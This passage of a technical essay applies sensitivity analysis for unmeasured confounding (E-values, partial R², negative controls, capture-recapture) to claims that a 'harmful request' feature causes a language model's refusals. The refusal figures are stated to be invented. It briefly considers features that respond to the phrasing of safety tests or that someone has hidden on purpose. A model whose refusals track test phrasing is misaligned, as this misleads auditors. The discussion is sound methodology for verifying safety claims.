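When outcomes are common, the data can bound the effect without any assumptions about a hidden cause. In the test, half of the requests have the named feature active, and the model refuses 900 of them. If the feature were active on all 2,000, the model would refuse those 900 and anywhere from none to all of the other 1,000, so the refusal rate would be between 45% and 95%. If it were active on none, the rate would be between 7.5% and 57.5%. The true risk ratio therefore lies between 45/57.5 = 0.78 and 95/7.5 = 12.7, however strong the confounding is.

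Sjölander derives these limits in general form and shows that they can be tighter than Ding and VanderWeele's. In the refusal test, they are tighter once a and b both reach about 15. The limits are much looser for rare outcomes. In a study of 29,105 people in their late sixties, 12.4% of smokers and 9.8% of people who had never smoked died within 44 months, a ratio of 1.28. The lower limit without assumptions is 0.12.

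Ding and VanderWeele claimed that some hidden cause could always bring the true ratio down to their bound. Sjölander's comparison shows that this is false, but he also proves that whenever their bound reaches 1, a true ratio of 1 is possible. A hidden cause as strong as the E-value could therefore always explain the finding away.

Peña (2021), in *Simple Yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding*, asks the analyst for two probabilities instead of ratios: M, the highest chance of the outcome in any combination of exposure and hidden cause, and m, the lowest. The lower limit on the risk ratio, for instance, is

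(P(outcome and exposed) + P(unexposed)·m) / (P(outcome and unexposed) + P(exposed)·M)

If the auditor assumes that no kind of request in the test has a refusal rate above 95% or below 5%, the ratio lies between 0.86 and 9.25. With M = 1 and m = 0, the method gives Sjölander's limits. Because the method assumes nothing about how common the hidden cause is in each group, the interval always contains 1. An auditor can therefore use it to bound how far the effect might be reversed, but not to show that an effect exists. Peña suggests computing his bounds alongside Ding and VanderWeele's and reporting whichever are tighter.

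Rosenbaum bounds, developed by the statistician Paul Rosenbaum, suit tests that match each exposed unit with a similar unexposed one. The analyst assumes that a hidden trait can multiply the odds of exposure by at most Γ within a pair, and makes no assumption about how strongly the trait affects the outcome. Suppose the auditor forms 1,000 pairs of requests, and the model refuses exactly one request in 780 of them. In 765 of those 780 pairs, the refused request is the one with "harmful request" active. If the named feature had no effect, the chance that the refused request was the one with the feature active would be at most Γ/(1 + Γ) in each of the 780 pairs. The result stays significant at the 5% level (one-sided) until Γ reaches about 33.

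### The dispute over E-values

By the end of 2018, researchers had reported 516 E-values in 87 papers, according to a survey that Sjölander cites. John Ioannidis and colleagues objected in 2019 that the E-value adds no information to the risk ratio it is calculated from. For large risk ratios, the E-value is close to double the ratio, minus 0.5, so a ratio of 6 gives an E-value of about 11.5. They also argued that reporting E-values automatically encourages researchers to call a finding robust without thinking about actual confounders.

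VanderWeele and Ding had anticipated part of this. They chose a fixed formula because analysts who set a and b themselves can pick values that make a result look robust. They propose no cut-off and insist that readers consider which confounders the study has already adjusted for. In a later reply, VanderWeele asked whether the critics also rejected Cornfield's conditions, which rest on the same reasoning.

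Evidence from practice partly supports the critics. Xiang, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference*, gave four chatbots the details of published studies and asked for E-values and a judgement. Three of the chatbots reproduced all 11 published E-values exactly. A study of back pain had described its results as "moderately robust", with E-values between 1.32 and 1.92. For the E-value of 1.32, one chatbot judged it highly likely that confounding could explain the association, and the other three thought it possible.

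Richard MacLehose and colleagues objected in 2021 that the formula assumes a worst case in which every exposed person has the hidden trait. Few real traits are that common among exposed people, so the formula may exaggerate what a realistic confounder could do. VanderWeele and Ding acknowledge that a rare confounder biases an estimate less, and that a confounder as strong as the E-value need not explain the finding away. In a model, testers can address this objection by counting how often a recorded feature is active. Suppose the feature with a = 3 and b = 4 is active on 30% of the requests with "harmful request" active and 10% of the others. For the requests with "harmful request" active, it can account for a factor of at most (1 + 3 × 0.3)/(1 + 3 × 0.1) = 1.46, which leaves a ratio of 4.1 instead of 3.

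Sjölander and Sander Greenland asked whether E-values are too optimistic or too pessimistic and answered "both and neither". An E-value can make a finding look too robust when readers compare it with one confounder at a time. Sjölander, citing Ioannidis and colleagues, notes that many unmeasured confounders may have a large combined effect. Suppose several unnamed features are independent within each group of requests and their effects multiply. If each is twice as common where the named feature is active and doubles refusals, each has a bounding factor of 4/3. Seven of them could explain away a ratio of 6, because (4/3)⁷ is about 7.5.

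VanderWeele and Ding's formula does cover this case, since U may stand for all seven features together, but the threshold of 11.5 then applies to the combination, and no single feature comes close to it. This objection seems the most serious for a model, because its dictionary may contain thousands of undescribed features.

### Near-copies of a feature

Cornfield's argument worked because nobody could name a trait nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers. VanderWeele and Ding note that even twofold or threefold effects are not particularly common in biomedical and social research, and that variables with effects that large on both exposure and outcome are rarer still. This experience does not apply to a model's internal features.

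Dictionaries often contain several features for what people would call one concept. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones, so "harmful request" may become separate features for weapons, drugs and malware. Some of these may be active on nearly the same requests as the named feature. Suppose an undescribed near-copy is active on 980 of the 1,000 requests where "harmful request" is active and on 20 of the other 1,000. It is 49 times as common in the first group (a = 49), so it needs to make refusal only 6.7 times as likely (b = 6.7). If the model refuses 91.6% of requests with the near-copy and 13.4% without it, the near-copy accounts for the entire association. The E-value of 11.5 overstates how strongly a near-copy must affect refusal, because it assumes that a and b are equal, and near-copies have a very large a.

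Adjusting for the near-copy doesn't solve the problem either, because the two features disagree on only 40 of the 2,000 requests, so any estimate of their separate effects would be very uncertain. If the near-copy causes the refusals and also detects danger, the claim about the named feature is wrong, but the model still refuses because it detects danger. If the near-copy causes them but responds to the phrasing of safety tests, the safety claim fails.

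Feature absorption produces the opposite error. A narrow feature activates in place of a broad one on some inputs that fit the broad feature's description. Suppose 120 of the 150 refusals without "harmful request" are responses to requests about nerve agents, which activate an undescribed nerve-agent feature instead. Excluding those requests, the model refuses 30 of 880, and the ratio rises from 6 to 26. The original ratio then understates how closely refusals follow the detection of harm. An E-value doesn't account for this, since it only covers hidden causes that make the effect look larger than it is.

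How testers choose requests can also create strong confounders. If the harmful requests come from a published safety benchmark and the harmless ones from ordinary conversations, the groups will differ in length, tone and formatting as well as danger. In a famous medical example from 1976, Ewan Cameron and Linus Pauling compared 100 terminal cancer patients who took vitamin C with 1,000 similar patients who did not. As Zhang and Small recount, the patients on vitamin C survived for about 210 days on average, compared with 50 for the others. A critic at the National Cancer Institute found evidence that doctors had classed the vitamin C patients as terminal much earlier in their illness than the others. Randomized trials later found no effect on survival.

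Testers with access to the model can run the equivalent of a randomized trial by changing the named feature themselves. If they replace its contribution with that from a harmless request and refusals among the 1,000 fall from 900 to 200, confounding cannot explain the drop. If refusals stay near 900, either the named feature has little effect or a near-copy can sustain the refusal alone, and the testers have to replace both together to find out which. Such edits can cause problems by creating unnatural activations, but where they are possible they are better evidence than any E-value. An auditor who has only the records can still use the curve of a and b if the report also lists the undescribed features most often active with the named one.

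## Bounds for graded outcomes

A refusal rate counts a request that the model barely refuses the same as one it refuses firmly. The refusal score s, the refusal logit minus the compliance logit, preserves that difference. Suppose the record of the 2,000 requests includes this score, and that it averages 2.4 where "harmful request" is active and −1.6 where it is not, a gap of 4 (these scores are invented). An unnamed feature could account for part of that gap, but risk ratios make no sense for a score that can be negative. Economists and political scientists often study graded outcomes such as income, and have developed sensitivity analyses for them. Applying these analyses to refusal scores is new here.

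### Omitted-variable bias

Regression fits an outcome as a weighted sum of other variables. Let D be 1 on requests where "harmful request" is active and 0 elsewhere, and let U do the same for an undescribed feature. The average scores are:

| | "Harmful request" active (D = 1) | "Harmful request" not active (D = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Undescribed feature active (U = 1) | 3.3 (700 requests) | 0.8 (200 requests) |
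| Undescribed feature not active (U = 0) | 0.3 (300 requests) | −2.2 (800 requests) |
| All requests | 2.4 | −1.6 |

All four averages fit s = −2.2 + 2.5D + 3U, so a regression on both features puts the effect of the named one at 2.5. An auditor with no record of U can only regress the score on D, and gets 4. The difference of 1.5 is the omitted-variable bias:

bias = γ × δ = 3 × 0.5 = 1.5

Here γ is the difference U makes to the score among requests with the same D, and δ is how much more common U is where the named feature is active (70%) than where it is inactive (20%). *Making sense of sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020) calls γ the confounder's impact and δ its imbalance.

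The impact and the imbalance both depend on the units of U, but the strength of an undescribed feature has no natural unit. Doubling the scale of U halves the impact and doubles the imbalance. Their product is also hard to use when many features act together, so Cinelli and Hazlett rewrote the bias in terms of shares of variance.

### Partial R²

R² is the share of a quantity's variance that some set of variables explains. A partial R² is a share of what other variables have left unexplained. The formula uses two of them:

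- R²_D: of the variance in the named feature that the recorded variables leave unexplained, the share that the omitted variable explains.
- R²_Y: of the variance in the score that the recorded variables and the named feature leave unexplained, the share that the omitted variable explains.

|bias| ≤ √(R²_Y · R²_D / (1 − R²_D)) × σ_Y/σ_D

σ_Y and σ_D are the standard deviations of the unexplained parts of the score and the named feature. In the example the auditor has recorded no other variables, and D is 1 on half the requests, so σ_D is 0.5. Let the unexplained variance of the score be 5, which makes σ_Y about 2.24 and the ratio 4.47. The undescribed feature explains 25.3% of the variance in D and 33.3% of the unexplained variance in the score. The formula gives √(0.333 × 0.253/0.747) × 4.47 = 1.5, the same as before.

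The two sides are equal when a linear regression omits a single variable, and the right-hand side is an upper limit when it omits several. The regression would combine the omitted variables into the one weighted sum that best predicts the score. That sum explains as much of the score as the whole set does, and at most as much of D. One pair of numbers can therefore cover thousands of undescribed features, along with their squares and products.

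The share R²_D can increase the bias much more than the share R²_Y can. R²_Y multiplies the bias by at most 1, whereas R²_D/(1 − R²_D) is 1 when R²_D is 50%, 9 when it is 90% and 99 when it is 99%.

### The robustness value

Regressing the score on the named feature gives a t-value (the estimate divided by its standard error) of 40, with about 2,000 degrees of freedom. The standard error equals σ_Y/(σ_D√df), where df is the degrees of freedom, so dividing t by √df gives the estimate on the scale of the bias formula:

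f = t/√df = estimate × σ_D/σ_Y, so f² = 1,600/2,000 = 0.8

The bias cancels the estimate when the square root in the bias formula equals f. If both partial R² terms have the same value r, this happens when

r²/(1 − r) = f², or r² + f²r − f² = 0, so r = ½(√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

Cinelli and Hazlett call this r the robustness value, which is 58% for f² = 0.8. An omitted variable cannot reduce the gap of 4 to zero if it explains less than 58% of the unexplained variance in the named feature and less than 58% in the score. If both shares reach 56%, it can bring the edge of the 95% confidence interval to zero.

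These values are high by the standards of social science. In Cinelli and Hazlett's example, a survey of refugees from Darfur, people physically injured in attacks scored 0.097 higher than comparable people on a 0-to-1 index of support for peace. With a t-value of 4.18 and 783 degrees of freedom, the robustness value is 13.9%, or 7.6% for the confidence interval.

The 58% is a guarantee only if both shares are below it. An omitted variable with a larger share of one needs less of the other:

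| Share of the named feature's variance explained (R²_D) | Share of the score's unexplained variance needed to cancel the gap (R²_Y) |
|---|---|
| Below 44% | No share is large enough |
| 44% | 100% |
| 58% | 58% |
| 80% | 20% |
| 92% | 7% |

The last row describes the near-copy from the earlier example, which could account for the entire gap while explaining only 7% of the unexplained variance in the score. An auditor who reported only the 58% would miss it. Cinelli and Hazlett recommend also reporting the 44%, the share of the score's variance that the named feature explains.

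The robustness value concerns the average score, which does not determine how many decisions would change. Lowering the score by 1 can reverse a refusal with a score of 0.5, but not one with a score of 6. The robustness value is also not the probability that the finding is right.

As with the E-value, statistical significance does not make a finding robust. If the t-value of 40 had come from two million requests, the robustness value would be 2.8%. Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett note in *sensemakr*, a guide to software for these calculations, that standard errors shrink as the sample grows while the bias stays the same. One advantage over the E-value is that the robustness value is the same for refusal and compliance, because swapping them only reverses the sign of the score.

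Lin and colleagues use "robustness value" for a different measure, the estimate divided by the scaling factor of the bias. In the refusal example, this is f, or 0.89. It can exceed 1 and is not a share of variance, so a reader who confuses the two measures will think the finding is stronger than it is.

### Flexible models

The linear regression above assumes that the named feature adds the same amount to every request's score, which is doubtful in a network where features interact. *Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021) extends the bound to average effects estimated with flexible machine-learning methods, such as random forests or neural networks.

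Their derivation compares a short analysis, which uses only the recorded variables, with a long one that also uses U. Each analysis uses the best prediction of the score (m_s in the short analysis, m in the long one) and a weight for each request (w_s or w), chosen so that the average of weight times prediction equals the effect. For a feature that is either active or inactive, requests where it is active get a weight of 1 divided by the probability that it is active, given the other variables in the analysis. Requests where it is inactive get a weight of −1 divided by the probability that it is inactive, given the same variables. In the refusal test both probabilities are one half in the short analysis, so the weights are 2 and −2. The average is ½ × 2 × 2.4 + ½ × (−2) × (−1.6) = 4, which is the effect.

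Write θ for the long effect, θ_s for the short one and E for an average over requests. Then

θ − θ_s = E[m·w] − E[m_s·w_s] = E[(m − m_s)(w − w_s)]

The other terms vanish because the corrections that U brings, m − m_s and w − w_s, are uncorrelated with anything the short analysis could compute. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average product of two quantities by their average squares:

|θ − θ_s| ≤ √(E[(m − m_s)²] × E[(w − w_s)²])

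The gradient bound uses the same inequality, applied to a dot product. Dividing E[(m − m_s)²] by the unexplained variance of the score gives R²_Y, and dividing E[(w − w_s)²] by the average squared short weight gives R²_D/(1 − R²_D). This gives Cinelli and Hazlett's formula with a new scaling factor, the square root of the product of the unexplained variance and the average squared short weight. In the refusal test, this factor is √(5 × 4) = 4.47, the same as before.

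For a feature that is either active or inactive, R²_D now measures how much U improves the average precision (1 divided by the variance) of predictions of that feature. The undescribed feature in the table of scores has an R²_D of 25.6% by this definition, instead of 25.3%. The bound on its bias is 1.51, slightly above the true bias of 1.5.

The two sides of the inequality are equal only if the two corrections are proportional. Chernozhukov and colleagues give an extreme case in which a hidden variable explains all the remaining variation in both the exposure and the outcome but causes no bias. The exposure depends on the variable's square and the outcome on the variable itself, and these two are uncorrelated. An analyst who has reason to think the corrections are only weakly correlated can multiply the bound by that correlation.

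The bound uses averages, so it can work where Rosenbaum's Γ does not. Γ has to cover the largest possible change in the odds of exposure. If a hidden trait follows a bell curve, its rare extreme values can change those odds without limit, so Γ is infinite however weak the trait is. Chernozhukov and colleagues calculate an R²_D of about 0.25% for one such trait. Feature strengths inside a model can also have rare, very large values. However, the bound can hide a few extreme requests, as an average KL can.

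### An example from retirement savings

Chernozhukov and colleagues applied their method to 401(k) plans, the tax-deferred retirement accounts that some American employers offer. In survey data from 1991, people eligible for a plan had $19,559 more in net financial assets than people who were not. Using random forests to adjust for income, age, education and five other traits reduced the difference to $9,002 assuming eligibility has the same effect on everyone, and to $7,949 without that assumption. The robustness values, allowing for sampling error, were 5.4% and 4.5%, respectively.

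Firms that offer these plans may differ from other firms in ways the survey did not record. Many also match their employees' contributions, up to 5% of salary. Chernozhukov and colleagues assumed that the omitted firm characteristics matter as much for savings as three years of the maximum match, and so explain about 4% of the unexplained variance in assets. They also assumed that these characteristics explain about 3% of the unexplained variance in eligibility.

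The bias is then at most $4,196 for the estimate of $9,002, which leaves an effect between about $4,800 and $13,200. With sampling error included, the lower limit is $2,497, or $1,383 for the estimate of $7,949. Omitted firm characteristics of this strength could therefore account for about half of the estimated effect, but not all. This conclusion depends on knowing how employers' matching works. We have no such knowledge about an undescribed feature, although named features may offer a comparison.

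### What changes inside a network

The activity at one layer of a model, across all token positions, completely determines the logits that follow, so no random noise limits R²_Y. The unnamed activity across the layer may therefore explain all the variance that the named features leave unexplained. An economist can argue that no omitted trait explains more than a small share of people's savings, because savings depend partly on luck, but that argument doesn't work for a model.

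The safe assumption is therefore R²_Y = 1, under which the gap of 4 is secure only if R²_D is below 44%. An auditor also can't use bounds from the data alone, as they could with refusal rates, because the score has no fixed minimum or maximum.

R²_D can reach 1 too, even though the unnamed part excludes the named feature's contribution. In the earlier three-number example, h is (4.2, 4.4, 2.5) and "harmful request" has direction (0.8, 0.6, 0) and strength 5. Suppose the dictionary computes that strength by taking the dot product of h with the direction, which is 6, subtracting 1, and setting any negative result to zero.

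Removing the named contribution leaves (0.2, 1.4, 2.5), whose dot product with the direction is exactly 1, as it is on every request where the feature is active. When the feature is inactive, the dictionary subtracts nothing, and the dot product is at most 1 and almost always less. A flexible enough predictor could therefore tell from the unnamed part alone whether the named feature was active.

The bound is then infinite, because 1 − R²_D is zero. Chernozhukov and colleagues rule this case out by requiring that the omitted variables leave some variance in the exposure. To get a finite bound, testers have to apply the formula to a smaller part of the unnamed activity, such as the 100 undescribed features most often active with the named one.

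They could also add some of those features to the regression as recorded variables, so that the bound covers only the rest. This lowers the unexplained variance of the score but can raise the average squared weight. Lin and colleagues describe this tradeoff for representations of text. Adding the near-copy would raise the average squared weight from 4 to 51. Unless the near-copy also explained much of the score, the scaling factor would rise from 4.47 to about 16, and even weak omitted features could then cancel the estimate.

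Testers do have one advantage over economists. The undescribed features are on record, so testers can estimate both partial R² terms:

1. Divide the requests at random into a training set and a held-out set.
2. On the training set, fit one model that predicts whether "harmful request" is active from the strengths of the chosen undescribed features. Fit another that predicts the refusal score from those strengths and the named feature.
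3. On the held-out set, divide each model's mean squared error by the error of a prediction that does not use the undescribed features, and subtract the result from 1.

The held-out set is essential if the predictors use the whole unnamed vector. With 4,096 numbers per request and only 2,000 requests, a linear regression can fit the training data perfectly even if the numbers are random.

Apart from sampling error, these estimates are only lower limits. Both partial R² terms are defined by the best possible predictor, and any other predictor's mean squared error is higher by the average squared distance between its predictions and the best ones. Suppose the chosen features have an R²_D of 60% and would therefore need an R²_Y of 53% to cancel the gap. The unexplained variance of the score is 5, and the best possible predictor would reduce it to 1, so the true R²_Y is 80%. A linear predictor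 that misses the interactions between features reduces it only to 3, which gives an estimate of 40%. The testers would wrongly conclude that these features cannot explain the gap.

A high estimate therefore counts against the claim about the named feature, while a low one may only mean that the predictor was weak. Testers can try stronger predictors and more requests until the estimates stop rising, but a better predictor may still exist.

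## Deciding how strong an unnamed feature could plausibly be

In the running example, a feature at the robustness value would explain 58% of the unexplained variance in both the named feature and the refusal score. The formulas do not show whether any feature comes close to that strength. Testers can defend an assumed strength by comparing it with named features, hiding a feature they already know, checking outputs that should not change, or estimating how many features they have missed. Applying these methods to bounds on refusals is new here, and the refusal figures are still invented.

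### Comparing with named features

Analysts often use a measured variable as a yardstick for an unmeasured one, which they call benchmarking or calibration. Suppose the strongest of the other named features explains 10% of the unexplained variance in the refusal score and 5% of that in "harmful request". By the bias formula, an equally strong unnamed feature could shift the gap between the average scores by

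√(0.10 × 0.05/0.95) × 4.47 = 0.32

which is 8% of the gap of 4. An unnamed feature with shares three times as large (30% and 15%) could shift it by 1.03, or 26%.

The finding may not be as safe as this comparison suggests, because the unnamed part contains thousands of features. If ten of them were each as strong as the strongest named feature, and their shares of explained variance added up, they would explain all of the unexplained variance in the score and half of the unexplained variance in the named feature. The bias could then reach 4.47, which is more than the gap.

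Informal benchmarks can also underestimate how strong an unnamed feature could be. A common method is to leave a measured variable out of the analysis and record how much the estimate changes. McClean, Branson and Kennedy (2024), in *Calibrated sensitivity models*, point out that this misses the joint effect of similar variables. If a dictionary contains two near-copies of a feature, leaving out either one changes almost nothing, because the other takes its place. Testers should therefore leave out the whole group of similar features at once.

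Adjusting for "harmful request" causes another error. Suppose a named feature X and an unnamed feature U are unrelated over all 2,000 requests, and each is active on 70% of the requests where "harmful request" is active and on 30% of the others. Within those two groups, X and U must be negatively related on average. If each adds 3 to the score, an analyst who makes this adjustment without a record of U will measure an effect of only 2.4 for X, because within the groups, requests with X lack U more often on average.

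Testers also cannot rely on a feature's description when choosing it as a yardstick for how strong an unnamed feature could be. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that are active on the word "green" and favour green-related tokens. Suppressing one changed a model's answer about the colour of grass from green to red, but suppressing the other did not change the answer, apparently because later layers use that feature for numerical colour codes.

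In ten groups of such look-alikes, Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick out the one feature that changed the answer. They scored its rankings so that 0 was perfect and guessing would average 0.5. Claude scored 0.457 when it saw only the passages that activate each feature, and 0.355 when it also saw the tokens each feature promotes and its connections to later features. A benchmark should therefore use measured effects.

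McClean and colleagues have two further complaints about informal benchmarking: researchers often do not justify their choice of yardstick, and they rarely account for the uncertainty in measuring it. Their calibrated sensitivity models make the yardstick part of the assumption:

U ≤ Γ × M

Here U is the unmeasured confounding, M is the measured confounding, and Γ is the upper limit on U/M (it is not Rosenbaum's Γ). In the simplest version, M is the most the estimate changes when you leave out one measured variable, and the true effect lies within ΓM of the estimate.

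McClean and colleagues tried this on 5,000 births in Pennsylvania. After adjustment, babies whose mothers smoked weighed 272 g less than others (95% confidence interval 184 to 360 g). The most influential measured confounder was the parents' education. Leaving it out changed the estimate by 47 g (interval 0 to 118 g). The effect stayed statistically significant until Γ reached about 3. Treating the 47 g as exact would have put that limit near 4, since 184/47 is 3.9. Accounting for its uncertainty can also strengthen a finding, because for Γ below 2 it made the interval tighter on the side nearer zero.

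In the refusal test, M is 0.32, so Γ would have to reach about 12 to cancel the gap. McClean and colleagues give no rule for how large Γ could plausibly be, and they warn that an analyst can make a finding look robust by choosing a favorable benchmark. For a model, U has to cover all the unnamed features together, while M covers a single named one, so assuming a Γ of 1 or 2 would be hard to defend.

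### Hiding a known feature

Testers can look for a defensible Γ by trying the procedure on cases where they know the answer, as epidemiologists do to test their methods. *Method Validity*, a chapter in the handbook of OHDSI, a research network that studies health records, calls such cases control hypotheses. Some are artificial. If a drug has no effect on some outcome, researchers can add enough invented instances of that outcome among its users to double the risk, then check whether their method finds a risk ratio of 2.

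For the refusal test, the procedure could have four steps:

1. Treat one named feature as unnamed, together with any near-copies of it.
2. Estimate the gap without it, and choose the yardstick from the features that are left.
3. Put the feature back into the analysis, and check whether the gap changes by more than the bound allowed.
4. Repeat this for every named feature and report the coverage, which is the share of cases where the bound held.

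This test can be too easy to pass. Suppose there are 200 named features, the yardstick is the largest change any remaining feature makes, and Γ is 1. If hiding one feature does not alter the changes measured for the others, the bound fails only when the hidden feature is the strongest. Coverage is then 199 out of 200 whatever the features are like, so it is not evidence for the bound.

Hiding many features at once is more informative. Suppose the testers hide a random half of the 200 features and divide the hidden half's joint effect by the largest single effect in the other half. If they do this for 1,000 random splits and the ratio is below 5 in 950 of them, a Γ of 5 gives 95% coverage. The unnamed part could then shift the gap by up to 5 × 0.32 = 1.6, which leaves a gap of at least 2.4.

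The 95% applies only if the unnamed part resembles a random half of the named features. The unnamed part probably contains more features, and researchers have not managed to describe them. A harder test would hide the features that researchers described last, or those whose descriptions scored worst. If coverage drops in that test, Γ has to go up. Even this test would not account for a feature that somebody has hidden on purpose.

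### Outputs the named feature should not affect

Laboratory scientists often repeat an experiment with the active ingredient left out. If they still see an effect, something else is producing it. In 2010, Marc Lipsitch and colleagues adapted this idea, called a negative control, for epidemiology. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) explains that a negative control outcome must share the confounders of the outcome under study but not be caused by the exposure. For example, older people who get a flu vaccine are less likely to die than those who don't, even before the flu season starts. The vaccine cannot have saved them yet, so they were probably healthier to begin with.

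A negative control for "harmful request" is an output that depends on how stilted the test phrasing is but not on how dangerous the request is. Most properties of the reply don't qualify. For example, whether it contains a numbered list depends on whether the model refuses, which in turn depends on the danger. Testers could instead append a question to each request about how formal its wording is, and use the model's answer as the control. The question comes after the site, so it doesn't change the activity there.

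Suppose the model calls 60% of the requests formal when "harmful request" is active and 30% when it is not, a ratio of 2. Testers can edit the named feature and see whether the answers about formality change, whereas epidemiologists have to argue from background knowledge that an exposure does not cause the control outcome. If the answers stay the same, the ratio of 2 comes from something that accompanies the feature, such as phrasing. The refusal ratio of 6 may then be partly due to phrasing too. Dividing 6 by 2 to correct for this would be a mistake, because phrasing may affect refusals more or less than it affects judgements of formality.

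*Negative controls* warns that two opposite biases can cancel, so a control that shows no bias does not rule out confounding. Bias in a control may also come from measurement error or from how the sample was selected. Bots and colleagues advise researchers to decide in advance which biases they are looking for and what they will count as a null result.

Testers can estimate the typical size of the bias if they have many negative controls. Bots and colleagues describe a method by Schuemie and colleagues, who used 37 controls in one application and 67 in another. These controls were exposures that do not cause the outcome, so any association between a control and the outcome was a sample of the bias. For refusals, testers could take 50 named features that can be edited without changing the refusal score, and compute how much the average score differs between requests where each feature is active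 and those where it is not.

Suppose these 50 gaps have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.9. Subtracting the mean from the observed gap of 4 leaves 3.7, and the 95% interval becomes 1.9 to 5.5. The ordinary interval, which allows only for sampling error, is 3.8 to 4.2. The method assumes that the controls' biases and the bias of "harmful request" come from the same bell curve. A feature for French text probably shares few confounders with "harmful request", and using controls like it would make the spread too small. Testers should therefore prefer controls that are active on similar requests.

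### Counting the features nobody has found

Lin and Liu's list of assumptions behind sparse autoencoders includes completeness, which means that the dictionary captures every feature that matters causally. Testers can count the undescribed features in a dictionary, but they can only estimate how many features it missed.

Disease registries have a similar problem when they estimate how many patients appear on none of their lists. The usual method, capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. Suppose two dictionaries of 10,000 features share 6,000. The second has found 60% of the features in the first. If it has also found 60% of all features, there must be 10,000/0.6, or about 16,700. In general

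N ≈ n₁n₂/m

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two lists and m is the number of shared entries. The two dictionaries contain 14,000 different features between them, so about 2,700 remain unseen.

This assumes that every feature has the same chance of getting into a dictionary. The figures below produce the same two dictionaries with unequal chances:

| | Number of features | Chance of being in a dictionary | In both | In neither |
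|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to find | 6,944 | 90% | 5,625 | 69 |
| Hard to find | 37,500 | 10% | 375 | 30,375 |
| Total | 44,444 | | 6,000 | 30,444 |

There are now about 30,400 unseen features, eleven times as many as the formula gives. The shared entries are mostly features that are easy to find, which makes both searches look more thorough than they were. On average, the formula gives the true number divided by 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the features' chances of being found divided by the mean of those chances. The number of features that no dictionary can find does not affect the estimate.

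In practice, some features are much more likely than others to appear in a dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries of 32,768 entries on one MLP block of Pythia 160M, changing only the random starting weights. Two of them shared 42% of their entries. If every feature had the same 42% chance of appearing in any dictionary, there would be about 78,000 features in all, and only about 1% of a dictionary's entries would be missing from all eight others in a set of nine (0.58⁸). The actual share was about 35%. The nine dictionaries therefore contain about 103,000 entries with no counterpart in the others, which is more than the estimated total. Dictionaries of 131,000 entries trained on Llama 3 8B overlapped by only 30%.

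Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 entries on one layer of GPT-2. They counted an entry as reappearing in another dictionary if that dictionary had an entry pointing in nearly the same direction (a cosine of at least 0.7). About 52% of entries reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The average reappearance rate was 75%, so the formula gives about 21,800 features. But each dictionary contains about 1,600 of the rare entries, and if each rare feature has at most a 5% chance of appearing in a dictionary, there must be at least 32,000 rare features.

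The overlap also depends on how researchers train a dictionary, so two teams could get very different estimates for the same model. The 10% applies to a design that keeps a fixed number of entries active. In an older design that penalises total activity, with about as many active entries, only 0.3% of entries were that rare, although the dictionary explained 83% of the variance instead of 89%. More training reduced the share of rare entries in the fixed-number design, but the share levelled off at about 8%.

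There may be no fixed population of features to count, in which case the formula has no correct value for m. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared a dictionary of 1,536 entries with one of 768. In the larger dictionary, 657 entries had no close match in the smaller one, and adding such entries to the smaller dictionary generally improved its reconstructions. The other 879 had a match, but the smaller dictionary has only 768 entries, so some must share one.

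Larger dictionaries also combine features into single entries. One entry for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people and Germany, among others. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary may have six entries, one for each colour and each shape, while a large one may have nine, one for each combination of colour and shape.

Matching by direction can also pair features that do different things. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, paired features from dictionaries trained on image models, removed each member of a pair separately, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the dictionary size. With those shares as the overlap,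 the formula would give a total of 1.4 to 8 times the size of one dictionary.

These results make capture-recapture unsuitable for setting an upper limit. Low overlap can still serve as a warning, because it means that one dictionary has missed many features. A count of features also doesn't measure how strong they are. To bound the effect on refusals, testers would learn more by measuring how much of the effect on the refusal score comes from features that a second dictionary also finds.

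### Whether unnamed features resemble named ones

Benchmarks, hidden-feature tests and capture-recapture all rely on the assumption that unnamed features are like the ones researchers have found. They may not be, because a dictionary gains little in training from a rarely active entry, and features with a clear theme are easier to describe. In the study by Gerasimov and colleagues, entries that almost always reappeared were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, against 0.18% for those that almost never did, and were 4.5 times as likely to have descriptions with a perfect score.

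The best argument for basing the benchmark on the strongest named features is that influential features are easier to find. If the dictionary omits a feature that changes the activations a lot, it leaves a large error, so training should pick that feature up. The unnamed features would then be weaker than the named ones, and the benchmark would overestimate their strength.

Gerasimov and colleagues removed a number of stable entries from a dictionary's reconstruction and, in a separate run, four times as many unstable ones, because unstable entries are active less often. Removing the unstable entries changed the model's predictions only modestly, while removing the stable ones did much more damage. The unstable entries mostly responded to word fragments and other surface patterns, such as words beginning with "Tro".

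Other results count against the reply. Paulo and Belrose also found that the rarest entries were the least likely to reappear, but some entries found in only one dictionary were active more often than the widely shared ones. Many of these unshared entries also had good descriptions, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

Gerasimov and colleagues also ran a test with known features. They built artificial activations by adding eight features at a time from a set of 100, all with the same coefficient. Eighty features had their own directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. Dictionaries recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but an entry for one of the 20 had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another dictionary. The dictionaries missed these features because their directions were crowded together, even though they had the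 same coefficient as the rest.

Something similar may happen in real models. In GPT-2, the unstable entries varied between dictionaries, but together they spanned roughly the same region of activation space. Testers could therefore treat that region as one large unnamed feature, replace all the activity in it at once, and use the measured effect instead of an assumed one. They also wouldn't need to count the features inside it.

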